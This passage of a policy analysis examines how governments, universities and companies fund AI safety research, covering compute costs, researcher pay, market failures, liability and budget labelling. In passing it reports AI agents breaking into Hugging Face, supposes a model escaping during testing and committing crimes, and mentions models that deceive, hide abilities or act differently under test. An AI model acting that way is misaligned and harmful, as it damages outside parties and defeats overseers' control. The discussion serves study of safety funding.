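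| United States | Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | $15 million, plus $5 million from philanthropy | 2023 and 2024 | Safety research |
| European Union | Outside help for the AI Office | About €9 million | Contracts offered in 2025 | Testing |
| Canada | Safety institute | C$50 million | Five years from 2024 | Research and testing |
| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre | S$50 million | Announced in 2022 | Research and testing, including privacy |
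| Australia | Safety institute | A$29.9 million | Announced in 2025 | Testing and advice |
| India | Safe and trusted AI | About ₹205 million | Five years from 2024 | Safety research |
| Japan, South Korea, China | Safety institutes or networks | Not established | | Testing, standards and research |

Governments seem to favour testing today's models over research on unsolved problems, judging by the institutes alone. Testing gives ministers an answer within weeks, while a new theory of alignment may take years and may fail. Governments also have advantages in testing that universities lack, such as classified knowledge of weapons and agreements for early access to models.

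Ordinary science budgets also fund safety-related research. In the NSF sample, robustness and interpretability together received about 8% of AI grant money. On a budget of $800 million, that would be $64 million a year, over six times the ceiling Congress set for the testing institute in fiscal 2024. The figures come from different years and the definition of robustness is broad, but the United States may well have spent more on safety-related research than on testing.

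Britain could be similar. UKRI's AI strategy is worth £1.6 billion over four years, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government to launch AI research lab to support ‘bold, high-risk’ innovation*. That averages £400 million a year. If 5% of it went to safety research, that would be £20 million a year, a third of the institute's average core budget before the October addition. At 15%, it would be £60 million, equal to that budget. To find out which is closer, someone would have to read and classify UKRI's grant records, as the Federation of American Scientists did for the NSF.

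Even a generous count of ordinary grants might include little work on the hardest problems, such as how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors. Most grants for robustness and fairness predate the models that made the hardest problems urgent. Of the British and American programmes described here, only the Alignment Project is explicitly devoted to alignment, and companies and philanthropic funders pay for part of it.

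## Why universities fall behind on frontier safety research

A grant can pay a university group's salaries, but it rarely lets the group study a frontier model closely. Companies produced 93 of the 102 notable AI models of 2025, according to Stanford HAI. Universities produced two, and collaborations between the two produced five. The list comes from Epoch AI, whose staff pick models that set records, attract many citations or have historical importance, so it leaves out many other models.

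University researchers still write most AI papers. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked publications to US Census records for 42,000 AI researchers. By 2019, companies employed 68% of them but accounted for about a third of AI papers.

### Computing, access, pay and engineers

*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 academics at 35 institutions about the computing they could use. The typical respondent had four GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, for a few days at a time. About 85% had no budget for renting cloud computing, and one reported waiting two to three days to use the university's GPUs. The survey dates from April 2024 and reached people through social media and word of mouth, so its figures are approximate.

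The second shortage is access to models and usage data. Developers released 47 of the 102 notable models of 2025 through an API, a connection that returns a model's answers but hides its internal activity. They withheld the training code of 81. Interpretability researchers can't apply most of their methods without a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Companies also hold the records of how people use their products and what goes wrong. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) points out that outsiders have to rely on incidents reported in the press and a few collections of released chats.

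Akcigit and colleagues found that the top 1% of AI researchers in industry earned about $1.9 million in 2021, compared with $392,000 for the top 1% in universities, both in 2015 dollars. The gap had grown fivefold since 2001. Most safety researchers are not in the top 1%, so a more useful figure is that researchers who left for a company ended up earning 63% more than similar ones who moved to another university. These data end before ChatGPT's release. Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025) described reported seven- and eight-figure offers from Meta to experienced researchers.

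Nobody seems to have counted the engineers in academic AI groups, but Khandelwal and colleagues measured how much good engineering speeds up training. Training a language model with 1 billion parameters on four A100 chips would take 41 days with default settings and 18 days after they tuned the software. Across the combinations of models and chips they compared, tuning made training 4.3 times faster on average. A group without someone who can do this needs more chips or more time to get the same result.

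Professors often do administrative work too. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) describes researchers who act as budget planners, project managers and compliance officers because their universities have too few support staff. Much of that work brings in no funding, since the NSF funded only 19% of proposals in fiscal 2025, down from 26% a year earlier.

### The price of one experiment

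Suppose a group wants to know whether removing texts about dangerous biology from the training data keeps a model from learning the subject. The group trains three models on the filtered data and three on the full data, because a single pair might differ by chance.

The training times below are Khandelwal and colleagues' estimates for Pythia, a family of open language models, on a machine with eight A100 chips. They price a five-year reservation of such a machine from Amazon at about $650,000. The reservation provides 350,400 chip-hours (5 years × 8,760 hours × 8 chips), so each costs about $1.86. The last column uses the average grant in Schmidt Sciences' research call, about $370,000.

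| Parameters | Days per run | Chip-hours for six runs | Cost | Share of the grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 9 | 10,368 | $19,000 | 5% |
| 2.8 billion | 35 | 40,320 | $75,000 | 20% |
| 6.9 billion | 77 | 88,704 | $165,000 | 44% |

The group could afford the 2.8-billion-parameter version, but the six runs would occupy the machine for 210 days, and a mistake in the filter would mean repeating three of them. The grant also has to cover salaries and the university's overheads. A group that needs a machine for only seven months can't get the five-year price, and at $2.50 an hour the largest version would cost $222,000, or 60% of the grant. Poor engineering, such as relying on default settings, could make training 2.3 to 4.3 times slower, which would raise the cost of the 2.8-billion-parameter version to between $170,000 and $320,000 even at the lower hourly price.

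Buying the machine for a little under $200,000 at 2024 prices makes sense for a department that will use it for years, but it still wouldn't bring the group near the frontier. Developers have disclosed parameter counts of around a trillion for their largest models, roughly 145 times that of the largest model in the table. Developers usually also train bigger models on more text, so the cost rises faster than the size.

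### The move to industry

The share of academic AI researchers who left for industry each year rose from 2.2% to 3.4% between about 2010 and 2021, according to Akcigit and colleagues. Among those under 40, it rose from 4.4% to 6.6%. About 70% of those who left were still in industry five years later.

Akcigit and colleagues compared researchers who left universities for industry with researchers of the same age and field who moved between universities in the same year. Three years after the move, those in industry were publishing about 65% fewer papers a year and obtaining 530% more patents, though from a low starting point. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) followed 150,000 computer scientists from 2005 to 2020 and found that publishing at AI conferences predicted a move to a top technology firm more strongly than a move to a university.

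The share of new AI PhDs taking industry jobs rose from 41% in 2011 to 71% in 2022, according to *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure* (Taufer, Mihalcea and colleagues, 2025). The trend may have weakened since then. Stanford HAI reports that the number of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada grew by 22% from 2022 to 2024, and that the additional graduates went into academia. This may be because universities are keeping more of their graduates or because companies are hiring fewer beginners.

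None of these studies separates safety researchers from other AI researchers. Someone who leaves a university for Anthropic's interpretability team may do more safety research than before, with better tools. The public loses if outsiders can no longer check the work or learn from it.

### Replication and training

A mistaken explanation can last for years when few groups can afford to test it, and Khandelwal and colleagues give CLIP as an example. CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images to text, was a large advance in 2021, and researchers at first credited its training objective, the score it learned to improve. Controlled experiments published in 2023 showed that the objective mattered less than they had thought. A similar delay in safety research could leave developers mistaken about why a safeguard works, and the safeguard might then fail when they change the model.

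Academics struggle to reproduce large experiments because they lack the original data, equipment and software, according to *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), the report of an NSF workshop. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) found that the share of papers with an industry author at five major AI conferences has fallen since peaking between 2018 and 2021.

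Evidence is mixed on whether research becomes less original when it moves to industry. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive* (2026) summarises a study of 143,000 AI researchers in which those who moved to industry later published less novel and less cited work. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026) cites another study in which industry teams' papers were more likely to be disruptive and highly cited. Both findings can be true, because the first study follows individuals over time while the second compares teams, and because companies may keep some of their most original work secret.

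A professor who leaves a university also stops taking doctoral students. Company fellowships replace some of this training, but they are short, while a doctorate gives a student several years to learn how to choose a problem.

### The problems companies study

Strauss and colleagues tested whether companies and universities study different risks. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They used a language model to help identify 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sort them into eight subjects. They also searched the titles and abstracts of all the papers for words linked to risks in actual use, such as "misinformation" and "hospital". They split the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions.

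Corporate safety research increasingly focused on alignment and pre-release testing, while research on bias came mainly from universities. The word search found 67 company papers and 217 university papers on risks that arise when AI is in use, which was 4% of the companies' generative AI papers and 6% of the universities'.

| Subject | Company papers | University papers | Companies' share (calculated) |
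|---|---|---|---|
| All generative AI | 1,527 | 3,578 | 30% |
| Misinformation | 8 | 53 | 13% |
| Medicine | 9 | 53 | 15% |
| Finance | 9 | 36 | 20% |
| Persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour | 6 | 16 | 27% |
| Accuracy, including invented facts | 24 | 28 | 46% |

For their size, companies wrote few papers on misinformation and medicine but many on accuracy. This fits Strauss and colleagues' explanation that commercial incentives influence what companies study, since customers stop paying for a model that invents facts. Strauss and colleagues also blame a preoccupation with existential risk, which focuses on the model itself as the main danger more than on how people use it.

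The evidence that companies and universities study different subjects is stronger than the evidence that companies neglect safety. Companies devoted 16% of their papers to safety and reliability, compared with 12% for universities. Both published little on risks in use, and the gap between their shares, 4% and 6%, is small. The search was also crude. Its medical terms were "hospital", "clinician" and "health insurance", so it would have missed an abstract that mentioned only patients. It also could not find research that companies kept private.

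Gaps in corporate research can also close. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) found no papers specifically on multi-agent safety from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. Google DeepMind has since helped fund outside research on the subject.

Money is only one reason academics avoid research on people who use AI. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, about 70% of them academics, and interviewed 17. The main obstacles to studies with human participants were time, money and recruitment. Technical researchers also tended to value such studies less, so a larger budget might not change what they choose to study.

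### What universities can do without a frontier model

Much safety research needs only a few chips and an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. A student can record such a model's internal activity, retrain it to behave deceptively, and test a deception detector on it. Retraining a model on four chips for two days uses 192 chip-hours and costs about $360 at the price above, so a hundred such runs would cost about $36,000.

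The NSF workshop report concluded that few researchers need hundreds of GPUs for weeks, while many need four to eight. In Khandelwal and colleagues' survey, 70–80% of academics used their chips to adapt existing models, run them or train small ones, and 57% used them to analyse models. The number of safety papers by authors with no known link to a specialised safety organisation has grown rapidly, which also suggests that a lack of frontier models hasn't stopped academic work.

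Some dangerous behaviour may appear only in very capable systems. For example, a model too weak to recognise a test can't be used to study models that behave differently when tested. Researchers can develop a method on a small model, but someone with access to a frontier model has to check whether it still works on that model.

Some researchers doubt that universities would choose the most relevant problems even with better equipment. Promotion often depends on winning grants, so Allen and Taufer argue that professors may study what funders will pay for instead of what they consider most important. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have far more citations for safety research than any of the six universities Strauss and colleagues examined, which gives these doubts some support. The evidence is limited, however, because papers about famous products attract attention whatever their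 quality, and Allen and Taufer rely partly on their own experience.

### Remedies

Public computing has delivered the most so far. The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives researchers free use of computing, data and models from public bodies and companies. It began as a pilot in January 2024, and the National Science Foundation (NSF) counts more than 800 research projects and over 25 private-sector partners. The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, but the NSF is making it permanent, according to GovExec (2026). The projects cover all of science, so the total doesn't show how many concern AI safety.

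The NSF awarded $35 million over five years in September 2026 for a centre to run the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, according to Bruch's *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (2026). The money pays for coordination and support, not for research or new machines, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. The computing must come from other budgets and partners. Shared machines also tend to serve universities that are already strong. Allen and Taufer report that from 2014 to 2023, researchers at the most research-intensive American universities made up about 71% of users of national computing resources and used roughly three quarters of the computing time.

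Britain's AI Research Resource includes Isambard-AI, a Bristol supercomputer with 5,448 Nvidia chips. The whole machine could supply the 40,320 chip-hours for the 2.8-billion-parameter experiment in less than eight hours. The European Union shares supercomputers with academics and companies through its EuroHPC programme, and Khandelwal and colleagues confirmed a Swiss plan to give universities 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. This capacity is ample for most academic experiments, but the figures don't measure how much safety research the machines have run. Research groups must also find their own engineers, as they must under Nvidia's computing pledge to British universities.

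**Structured access** would let approved outsiders study models or usage records under agreed limits. Strauss and colleagues propose that verified academics receive samples of usage data with personal details protected, that accredited auditors see more under confidentiality agreements, and that regulators can demand the rest. So far, companies have given deeper access mainly to government institutes and a few specialised organisations, and none of the four groups in OpenAI's first embedded assessments is a university. In *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Chesterman and Loy (2026) want universities to stop competing at the frontier and become independent judges of research instead. To do this for frontier models, universities would need access that most of them don't have.

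**Legal protection** would help researchers who test products without the company's permission. Someone who tries to make a chatbot explain how to build a weapon may break its terms of use, and could lose their account or face a lawsuit. A safe harbour would protect testers who act in good faith and follow set rules. Strauss and colleagues compare it to American banking law, which requires banks to report suspicious transactions and shields them from lawsuits over those reports. They want similar protection for AI companies that share data and for researchers who use it. This too is an untested proposal. It would cost a government little, but it would protect only the testing that outsiders can already do, and wouldn't give them access to a model's weights.

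Joint appointments let a researcher work for a company while keeping a university post. They are becoming more common without government help. Akcigit and colleagues found that AI academics held second jobs more often after 2017, and their data miss most consulting work. Others take leave. Jewish World Review's *AI poaching* names the economists Chad Jones and Anton Korinek, who joined Anthropic, and Alexander Imas, who joined Google. These arrangements give academics access to data and computing, and may bring some of them back to teach. But a professor on leave supervises few students, and one paid by Anthropic is poorly placed to judge its models independently.

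## Why companies underinvest in some safety research

A company has a financial reason to pay for safety research when it expects to gain more than it spends. The same research may also help rivals, other firms' customers and people who never use AI, but none of that adds to the company's profit. Economists call it a market failure when firms acting in their own interest produce less of something than would be best for society. Several such failures affect safety research, some kinds much more than others.

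### Spillovers

The economists Richard Nelson, in 1959, and Kenneth Arrow, in 1962, explained why companies do too little basic research. A company can keep the profit from a machine it builds, but competitors can benefit from its research by reading its papers, hiring its researchers or copying its products. Benefits to those who didn't pay for the research are called spillovers. A company also can't easily sell an idea, because buyers want to know what it is before paying and no longer need to pay once they know.

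In this invented example, a company could develop a method for detecting when a model deliberately gives false answers. The sums are in millions of dollars.

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Value to the company that develops the method | 6 |
| Value to four rivals, at 6 each | 24 |
| Value to the public | 40 |
| Total value | 70 |
| Cost | 10 |

Society would gain 60 after costs, but the company would lose 4, so it doesn't develop the method. Each rival would also lose 4 by developing it alone. The five companies could split the cost at 2 each and all gain, but each would gain more if the other four paid. A government grant of slightly more than 4 would change the first company's decision.

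Now suppose the method is worth 12 to the company that develops it, perhaps because customers will pay more for a model that deceives them less. The company makes a profit of 2 without a grant. A grant of 4 would raise that profit to 6 but lead to no extra research, so it would have no additionality. The spillovers are 64 in both cases, so large spillovers alone don't justify a grant. An official also has to know whether the company would do the work anyway, and a company that wants the grant has a reason to say it wouldn't.

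If the company kept the method secret, its rivals and the public might receive little of the 64. The government could then gain by paying for publication. *Securing America's AI Future* (2025), by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), accounts for this possibility by recommending federal support for research that companies lack commercial reasons to prioritise or to publish.

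Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, applies the theory to frontier AI. He accepts that companies invest heavily in refining established methods, such as training on people's ratings of a model's answers, but argues that they do too little exploratory research, such as attempts to build systems with mathematical guarantees of safety. Exploratory research mostly produces ideas, which spill over to other companies more easily than physical assets do. Its costs also come early and don't depend on how many customers a company later has, so when several companies divide the market, each has fewer sales from which to recover them.

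Trout relies on general economic findings and on how young the research fields are, rather than measuring how much safety research spills over. He also works for a company that insures AI risks, and his main proposal is compulsory insurance. But his argument about exploratory research is the usual argument for public science grants and doesn't depend on his views about insurance.

### Harm to outsiders

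An externality is a harm or benefit to people who had no part in the decision that caused it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of sexual images made without the subject's consent. The victim suffers psychological and social harm even if she has never used the system that made the images, and the company that sells the system doesn't lose her as a customer.

Trout separates accidents that harm customers from accidents that harm third parties. A customer who gets bad advice from a chatbot may cancel the subscription, so the company has a commercial reason to improve the advice. If a model escapes during testing and commits crimes on other people's computers, the victims are not customers and can't put pressure on the company by cancelling. The economic studies Trout reviews suggest that markets encourage care fairly well when accidents harm customers, and that legal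 liability matters much more when they harm third parties.

Liability works badly when harm is delayed, spread over many people or hard to trace. If nobody can establish which model wrote many false news stories, the people harmed by them cannot sue its developer. Companies may also have a reason not to look for harm. Strauss and colleagues argue that findings about a product's dangers could reduce its sales or bring tighter regulation. They point to lawsuits against Character.ai, whose chatbots allegedly encouraged self-harm among teenagers. An internal study of that danger could protect users, but it could also give the plaintiffs evidence.

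### The limit on liability

A court can make a company pay for harm to outsiders, but the company can't pay more than it has. If a company worth $800 billion has a model with a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion in damage, the expected damage is $50 billion. The shareholders can lose at most the whole company, so their expected loss is at most 1% of its value, or $8 billion. The remaining $42 billion or more falls on the victims, or on taxpayers if the government compensates them.

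If a $20 billion research programme could remove the danger, it would save society $30 billion after costs. But the shareholders would spend $20 billion to avoid an expected loss of $8 billion, leaving them $12 billion worse off. Companies may also underestimate the danger. A founder who puts the chance of disaster at 0.1% would see an expected loss of only $0.8 billion, and Trout thinks such overconfidence is common in a young industry with many start-ups.

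Economists call a company judgment-proof when it can't pay for all the damage it might cause. Trout concluded that this isn't the main problem in frontier AI, though he had expected it to be. He judged that the largest technology firms could survive an unexpected $20 billion bill, but that several start-ups probably couldn't at their 2025 valuations. Those valuations are now far out of date. He put Anthropic at about $60 billion, compared with about $1.5 trillion at its stock-market listing.

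Anthropic is worth $1.5 trillion, so its shareholders could easily absorb a $20 billion loss. But in the example above, a company of that size would count only $15 billion of the $50 billion expected loss and would still reject the research programme. The limit on liability therefore matters most for disasters that cost trillions. Trout also doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash. This is only his intuition, and he cites studies of environmental damage that found strong evidence that firms take less care when they can't pay for the damage.

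### Buyers who cannot judge safety

Customers can only reward safety that they can see. A bank choosing between two AI systems can check how accurately each one answers its questions, but it would find it much harder to tell which is more likely to leak client records under an unusual attack. If both look equally safe, the bank may buy the cheaper one, and the developer that spent more on security gets nothing for it.

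Developers also lose sales when buyers are unsure of the risks. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) reports that large firms don't know how to measure the risks of AI, which slows adoption. Some suppliers have promised unlimited compensation to keep up their sales. Trout sees these promises and new insurance products as signs that the market is starting to deal with small and medium-sized failures.

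Buyers who can't tell developers apart may judge the industry as a whole. A careless company then benefits from its rivals' caution, and one company's accident hurts them all. After a reactor partly melted down at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants and share good practice. Trout considers this an unusually successful case of industry self-regulation. But the operators acted only after an accident, and a federal regulator could revoke their licences.

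Independent tests would help buyers, but it is hard to make money from them. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that a published test is a public good, meaning that using it doesn't use it up and nobody can easily be kept from using it. The group that makes the test pays for it, while regulators, buyers and other researchers share the benefit. As models improve, reliable tests become more valuable but also cost more, because the models outgrow the old tests.

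The argument applies less well to tests whose questions are kept secret. Testers often keep questions private because published ones may end up in a model's training data. They can then charge developers for results, which makes the test partly a private service. This creates a different problem, because a developer who pays for a test can also choose the tester.

### The race

A developer that notices strange behaviour in a new model might want three months to study it before release. If a rival releases a similar model in the meantime, the developer could lose customers and investors. Even a responsible rival might release first if it hasn't found the problem.

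*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies racing from AI that can automate programming to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company keeps the commercial gain from arriving sooner but bears only part of the danger that its speed creates. With Gan's illustrative numbers, the companies take 18 months when they race and 69 months under a common rule. If one company slows down alone, its rivals slow down only partly, so the danger falls much less than under a common rule.

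Gan's model also suggests that research has a limited effect during a race. In his starting case, companies use 5% of their computing for safety and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Raising every company's safety share to 25% lowers that chance to about 54%, while the common slower pace lowers it to about 4%. More computing helps so little because Gan assumes that half of what companies learn about safety needs no dedicated computing and the other half grows with the square root of the safety share. Five times the computing therefore produces about 1.6 times the learning.

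These percentages are not forecasts. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and different assumptions about the returns to safety research would change the comparison. The effect on time depends less on such assumptions. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if developers replace their models twice as quickly, researchers have half as long to use each one for safety work. A large grant can't fully make up for the lost time.

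Self-interest can restrain a race between companies. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that would both lose all future profits in a disaster. Both always race when the risk is low and hold back when it is high, and either outcome is possible in between. Faster progress on safety makes restraint easier to sustain, while hidden capabilities make it harder because a firm can build up a lead before its rival notices. On this account, published safety research could do some good even if it didn't fix a particular AI model, but the firms still respond only to their own losses and not to everyone else's.

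There is also a little experimental evidence. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people playing a simplified race were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind. The players had much less at stake than company boards do, but the result fits Trout's suspicion that start-ups losing money worry more about falling behind than about a rare disaster.

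### Which research companies will pay for

Several of these failures affect some kinds of research at once but barely affect others. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* sorted 80 company papers from 2022 to mid-2024 by kind of research and examined whether reputation, regulation or a more useful product gave companies a reason to do each kind. The last column of the table below gives its counts. The ranking by private return is a judgement based on the mechanisms described above.

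| Research | Effect on the company that pays | Private return | Share of the 80 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product reliability | Keeps customers who would leave over wrong answers | High | No separate category |
| Training on human feedback | Makes models more helpful and less offensive | High | 39% |
| Robustness | Prevents embarrassing failures and misuse | Medium | 13% |
| Control of AI agents | Protects the company's own systems | Medium | 0% |
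| Interpretability | May help find faults and meet rules on explaining decisions | Medium | 24% |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Inform release decisions, but may delay a product | Low to medium | 11% |
| Multi-agent safety | Deals with problems that no single company controls | Low | 0% |
| Basic alignment theory | Gives distant, uncertain results that rivals can use | Low | 3%, counting only safety by design |
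| Independent testing | Can embarrass the company while outsiders benefit | Low, or negative | Not applicable |

Safety by design means building systems that are safe from the start, for example by proving mathematically that they will behave in certain ways. The table leaves out papers on smaller subjects, such as honesty and unlearning (making a model worse at dangerous tasks).

The number of papers companies publish on a topic is a poor guide to how much they gain from the research. Interpretability research is easy to publish without helping attackers, but some robustness research is not, so companies may do more robustness research than the table shows. Many employees also care about safety for its own sake, so some papers may not reflect an expected return to the company. The table's count of zero papers on control was especially misleading as a forecast, since OpenAI's costly new safety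 monitoring is a form of control.

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* considered incentives as well as paper counts, and judged companies likely to keep neglecting multi-agent safety, safety by design and "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study the behaviour and test remedies. It did not list control among these areas. The predictions are from 2024, so an official should check what companies have done since then before funding any of the three.

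### Assurance as a collective good

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants Congress to fund the science of AI assurance, which it describes as a collective good that the market won't supply fast enough. ARI makes this case in *Preventing the Next Hugging Face Hack*, written after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. It attributes the shortfall to market pressure, rivalry between executives, uncertain returns and competition between countries. It adds that the research is extremely difficult because developers can't inspect a model line by line as they would ordinary software.

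Companies have too little incentive to develop general safety methods. If a researcher discovers how to tell when a model is hiding its abilities, every tester can use the discovery, so no company can recover its full value. This argument is weaker for routine assurance. A hospital that pays for an audit of its diagnostic software gets most of the benefit itself, and an auditor can make a living from such work.

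The difficulty ARI points to strengthens the case for public money only when it makes the returns too distant or uncertain for a private investor, as it may in alignment theory. Difficulty alone doesn't establish a market failure. Training a frontier model is also extremely difficult, and companies spend billions of dollars on it because they expect to profit.

The Hugging Face incident also gives the theory mixed support. It fits in that the agents harmed an outside company, but OpenAI had strong reasons of its own to stop them, since the break-in damaged its reputation and contributed to a costly pause in training. The incident is better evidence that current safeguards are inadequate than that OpenAI lacked an incentive to improve them.

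*We have no science of safe AI*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, makes a similar case by comparing AI with medicines and nuclear power, where it says spending on safety often exceeds spending on performance. Drug companies, however, pay for large safety trials mainly because they can't sell a medicine without them. The comparison shows that rules can make companies spend on safety, but not how much of the missing work in AI requires a grant.

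### Profits from safer products

One objection to this argument is that safe products sell better. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI company that supplies several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use its chatbot. An agency suffers if the chatbot gives a customer wrong legal advice, so it will pay more for a safer model or improve the model on its own. Competition generally leads the agencies to invest more in safety than would maximise the whole industry's profit.

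The AI company may still invest too little. Its improvements help every agency, but it negotiates a fee with each one separately and receives only part of the value. As a group, the agencies would be willing to pay for more safety, but no single agency has a reason to pay for the benefit to the others. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks, where the market's incentives are weakest.

The objection therefore holds for much everyday reliability work. An official who funds a company to make its chatbot invent fewer facts is probably paying for the method worth 12 in the first example.

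### Safety work that speeds up capabilities

Public money could also make AI more dangerous if the research helps companies build more powerful systems. The standard case is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which began as safety research. The method in the first example brings society a net gain of 60. If publishing it also caused more than 60 in harm by speeding up dangerous capabilities, the government should not pay for it, even though it improved safety.

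The same overlap makes a subsidy less necessary, because a company can profit from work that improves its models. Officials therefore have a second reason to be cautious about funding such projects. CFG also warns of safetywashing, and a generous grant programme would give companies another reason to do it.

But refusing to fund anything that might help capabilities would rule out too much. A better understanding of how models work could help engineers make them faster and also help inspectors find hidden faults. Publication doesn't necessarily speed up a race, either. In Gan's model, companies slow to the coordinated pace if they all publish every capability finding immediately, because none can get ahead. This is only limited reassurance, because real companies publish late and keep some findings private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. Research that helps people detect danger,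 such as a test for deception, will often be safer to fund than research that makes a model better at following instructions.

### Government failure

When a market fails, a government could improve matters, but it won't necessarily do so. Officials usually know less than researchers about which theories of alignment are promising, and less than companies about which projects would go ahead without public funding. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who warn that intervention in AI could mainly protect the companies already in the lead. Research grants carry a similar risk because large developers have the staff to write good applications.

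Governments also have a mixed record with rare disasters. The American terrorism insurance programme charges the same rates whatever the risk, and Trout cites evidence that this has made insurers less careful than those in similar programmes abroad. The prospect of a government rescue can make companies less careful in the same way.

Public research has a better record. ARI says that grants from the US National Institutes of Health increased the number of biotechnology patents without driving out private investment, and it cites the Human Genome Project as public research that later discoveries depended on. Both examples are encouraging, but biotechnology firms can patent a drug and sell it, while a company that builds on a public discovery in alignment theory may have nothing comparable to sell. A grant for alignment theory could therefore lead to less private follow-up than grants did in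 medicine, and the government might have to keep paying for longer.

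## Why policymakers often misread the funding

There is little direct evidence that policymakers misread the funding for AI safety research. Journalists, advocates and pollsters have asked policymakers whether they use AI, what risks they see and how they would regulate it, but seem rarely to have asked how much they think is spent on safety.

The available evidence is mostly about policymakers' general knowledge of AI. *An aging Congress attempts to regulate AI without using it* (Otterbein, Solender and Kight, 2026) draws on interviews with more than two dozen members of Congress and governors who had never or rarely used AI. Rosa DeLauro, the top Democrat on the House committee that drafts federal spending bills, said she needed a "primer on AI". But another member, Don Beyer, went back to university for a master's degree in machine learning. A politician can also read a budget correctly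 without having used a chatbot.

García Martínez (2025) estimated in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that 80–85% of the British parliamentarians she briefed were only somewhat familiar with AI. This is her impression of people who agreed to meet her, and she works for ControlAI, which campaigns for binding rules on the most powerful systems. Members of Parliament typically have three to five staff, many of them busy with constituents' problems.

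Surveys mostly report opinions on regulation. Povaddo's *The Tipping Point Is Here* (2026) found that 92% of American policy experts wanted more regulation, and HillFaith's *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) found that 57% of aides preferred a mix of federal and state rules. Schiff's *How new issues become polarized* surveyed 129 state legislators to study whether AI was becoming a partisan issue.

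Concern about catastrophic risk from AI is no longer rare, at least in Washington. In *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?*, Amram (2026) counted 42 senators in the next Congress who have made statements taking it seriously. Claude graded the senators first, and Amram checked the grades for nearly all of them. But a senator can take the risk seriously and still assume that companies are paying for the necessary research.

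How often officials misread the funding is unknown. Audit reports and ministers' written answers to parliamentary questions would be good places to look for documented mistakes. The evidence does support an account of how a careful official could go wrong.

### Budgets without a safety category

The Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, had difficulty tracing five years of US federal money for AI research. It found no standardised, timely and accurate reporting of what Congress had approved, so its analysts relied on agencies' budget requests and various other sources (SCSP, 2024).

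A budget request is the first of several figures for the same programme. Congress may authorise one sum, which sets how much it could provide, and then appropriate a different one, which is what the agency can use. Many science agencies have received less than the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorised. If Congress doesn't pass a budget in time, a stopgap law usually keeps agencies at about the previous year's level. Policymakers who treat an authorisation as spending could therefore be wrong by a wide margin.

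An official who wants to know how much of the money goes to safety can start with SCSP's total of roughly $3 billion a year and divide it among agencies, five of which consistently make the largest investments. Below them are more than 200 research programmes. SCSP describes the parts of AI as talent, data, hardware, algorithms, applications and their integration. Safety is not on the list, and a project on detecting deception in a language model would involve several of these parts. To find the amount spent on safety, the official would have to read individual grants, as the Federation of American Scientists did for the NSF.

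The total is also too imprecise to show a change in safety funding. One per cent of $3 billion is $30 million, four times the $7.5 million of public money that the NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme awarded in an average year. Congress could end a programme of that size without visibly changing the total.

Governments could make safety funding easier to find by recording a main and a secondary aim for every AI grant, with safety research as one of the options. The labels would be imperfect, as ETO's labels for articles were, and applicants would have a reason to choose "safety" if it brought in money. But officials could read a sample of grants and correct flawed labels, which is much less work than classifying every grant from scratch.

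### Programme titles

Programme titles are a poor substitute for such labels, because funders use the same words for different work.

| Word | What it may cover | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy | Fairness, privacy, interpretability and robustness | Robustness and safety received about half the NSF money for these subjects |
| Responsible | How an organisation uses AI | A bank checks its lending software for bias |
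| Secure | Protecting AI systems, or protecting the public from people who misuse them | Most of Britain's October 2026 money for AI security went to biosecurity and cyber defence |
| Safe | Anything from preventing catastrophes to reducing everyday errors | India's "safe and trusted AI" money supports work on bias |

Official documents can be vague about the risks themselves. *Regulating AI* (2026) compared reports by US state legislative committees with academic research, found that the committees tended to discuss risk in cursory, unspecific terms, and called for clearer terminology. A committee that hasn't said which harm it wants to prevent can't easily tell whether a research programme addresses it.

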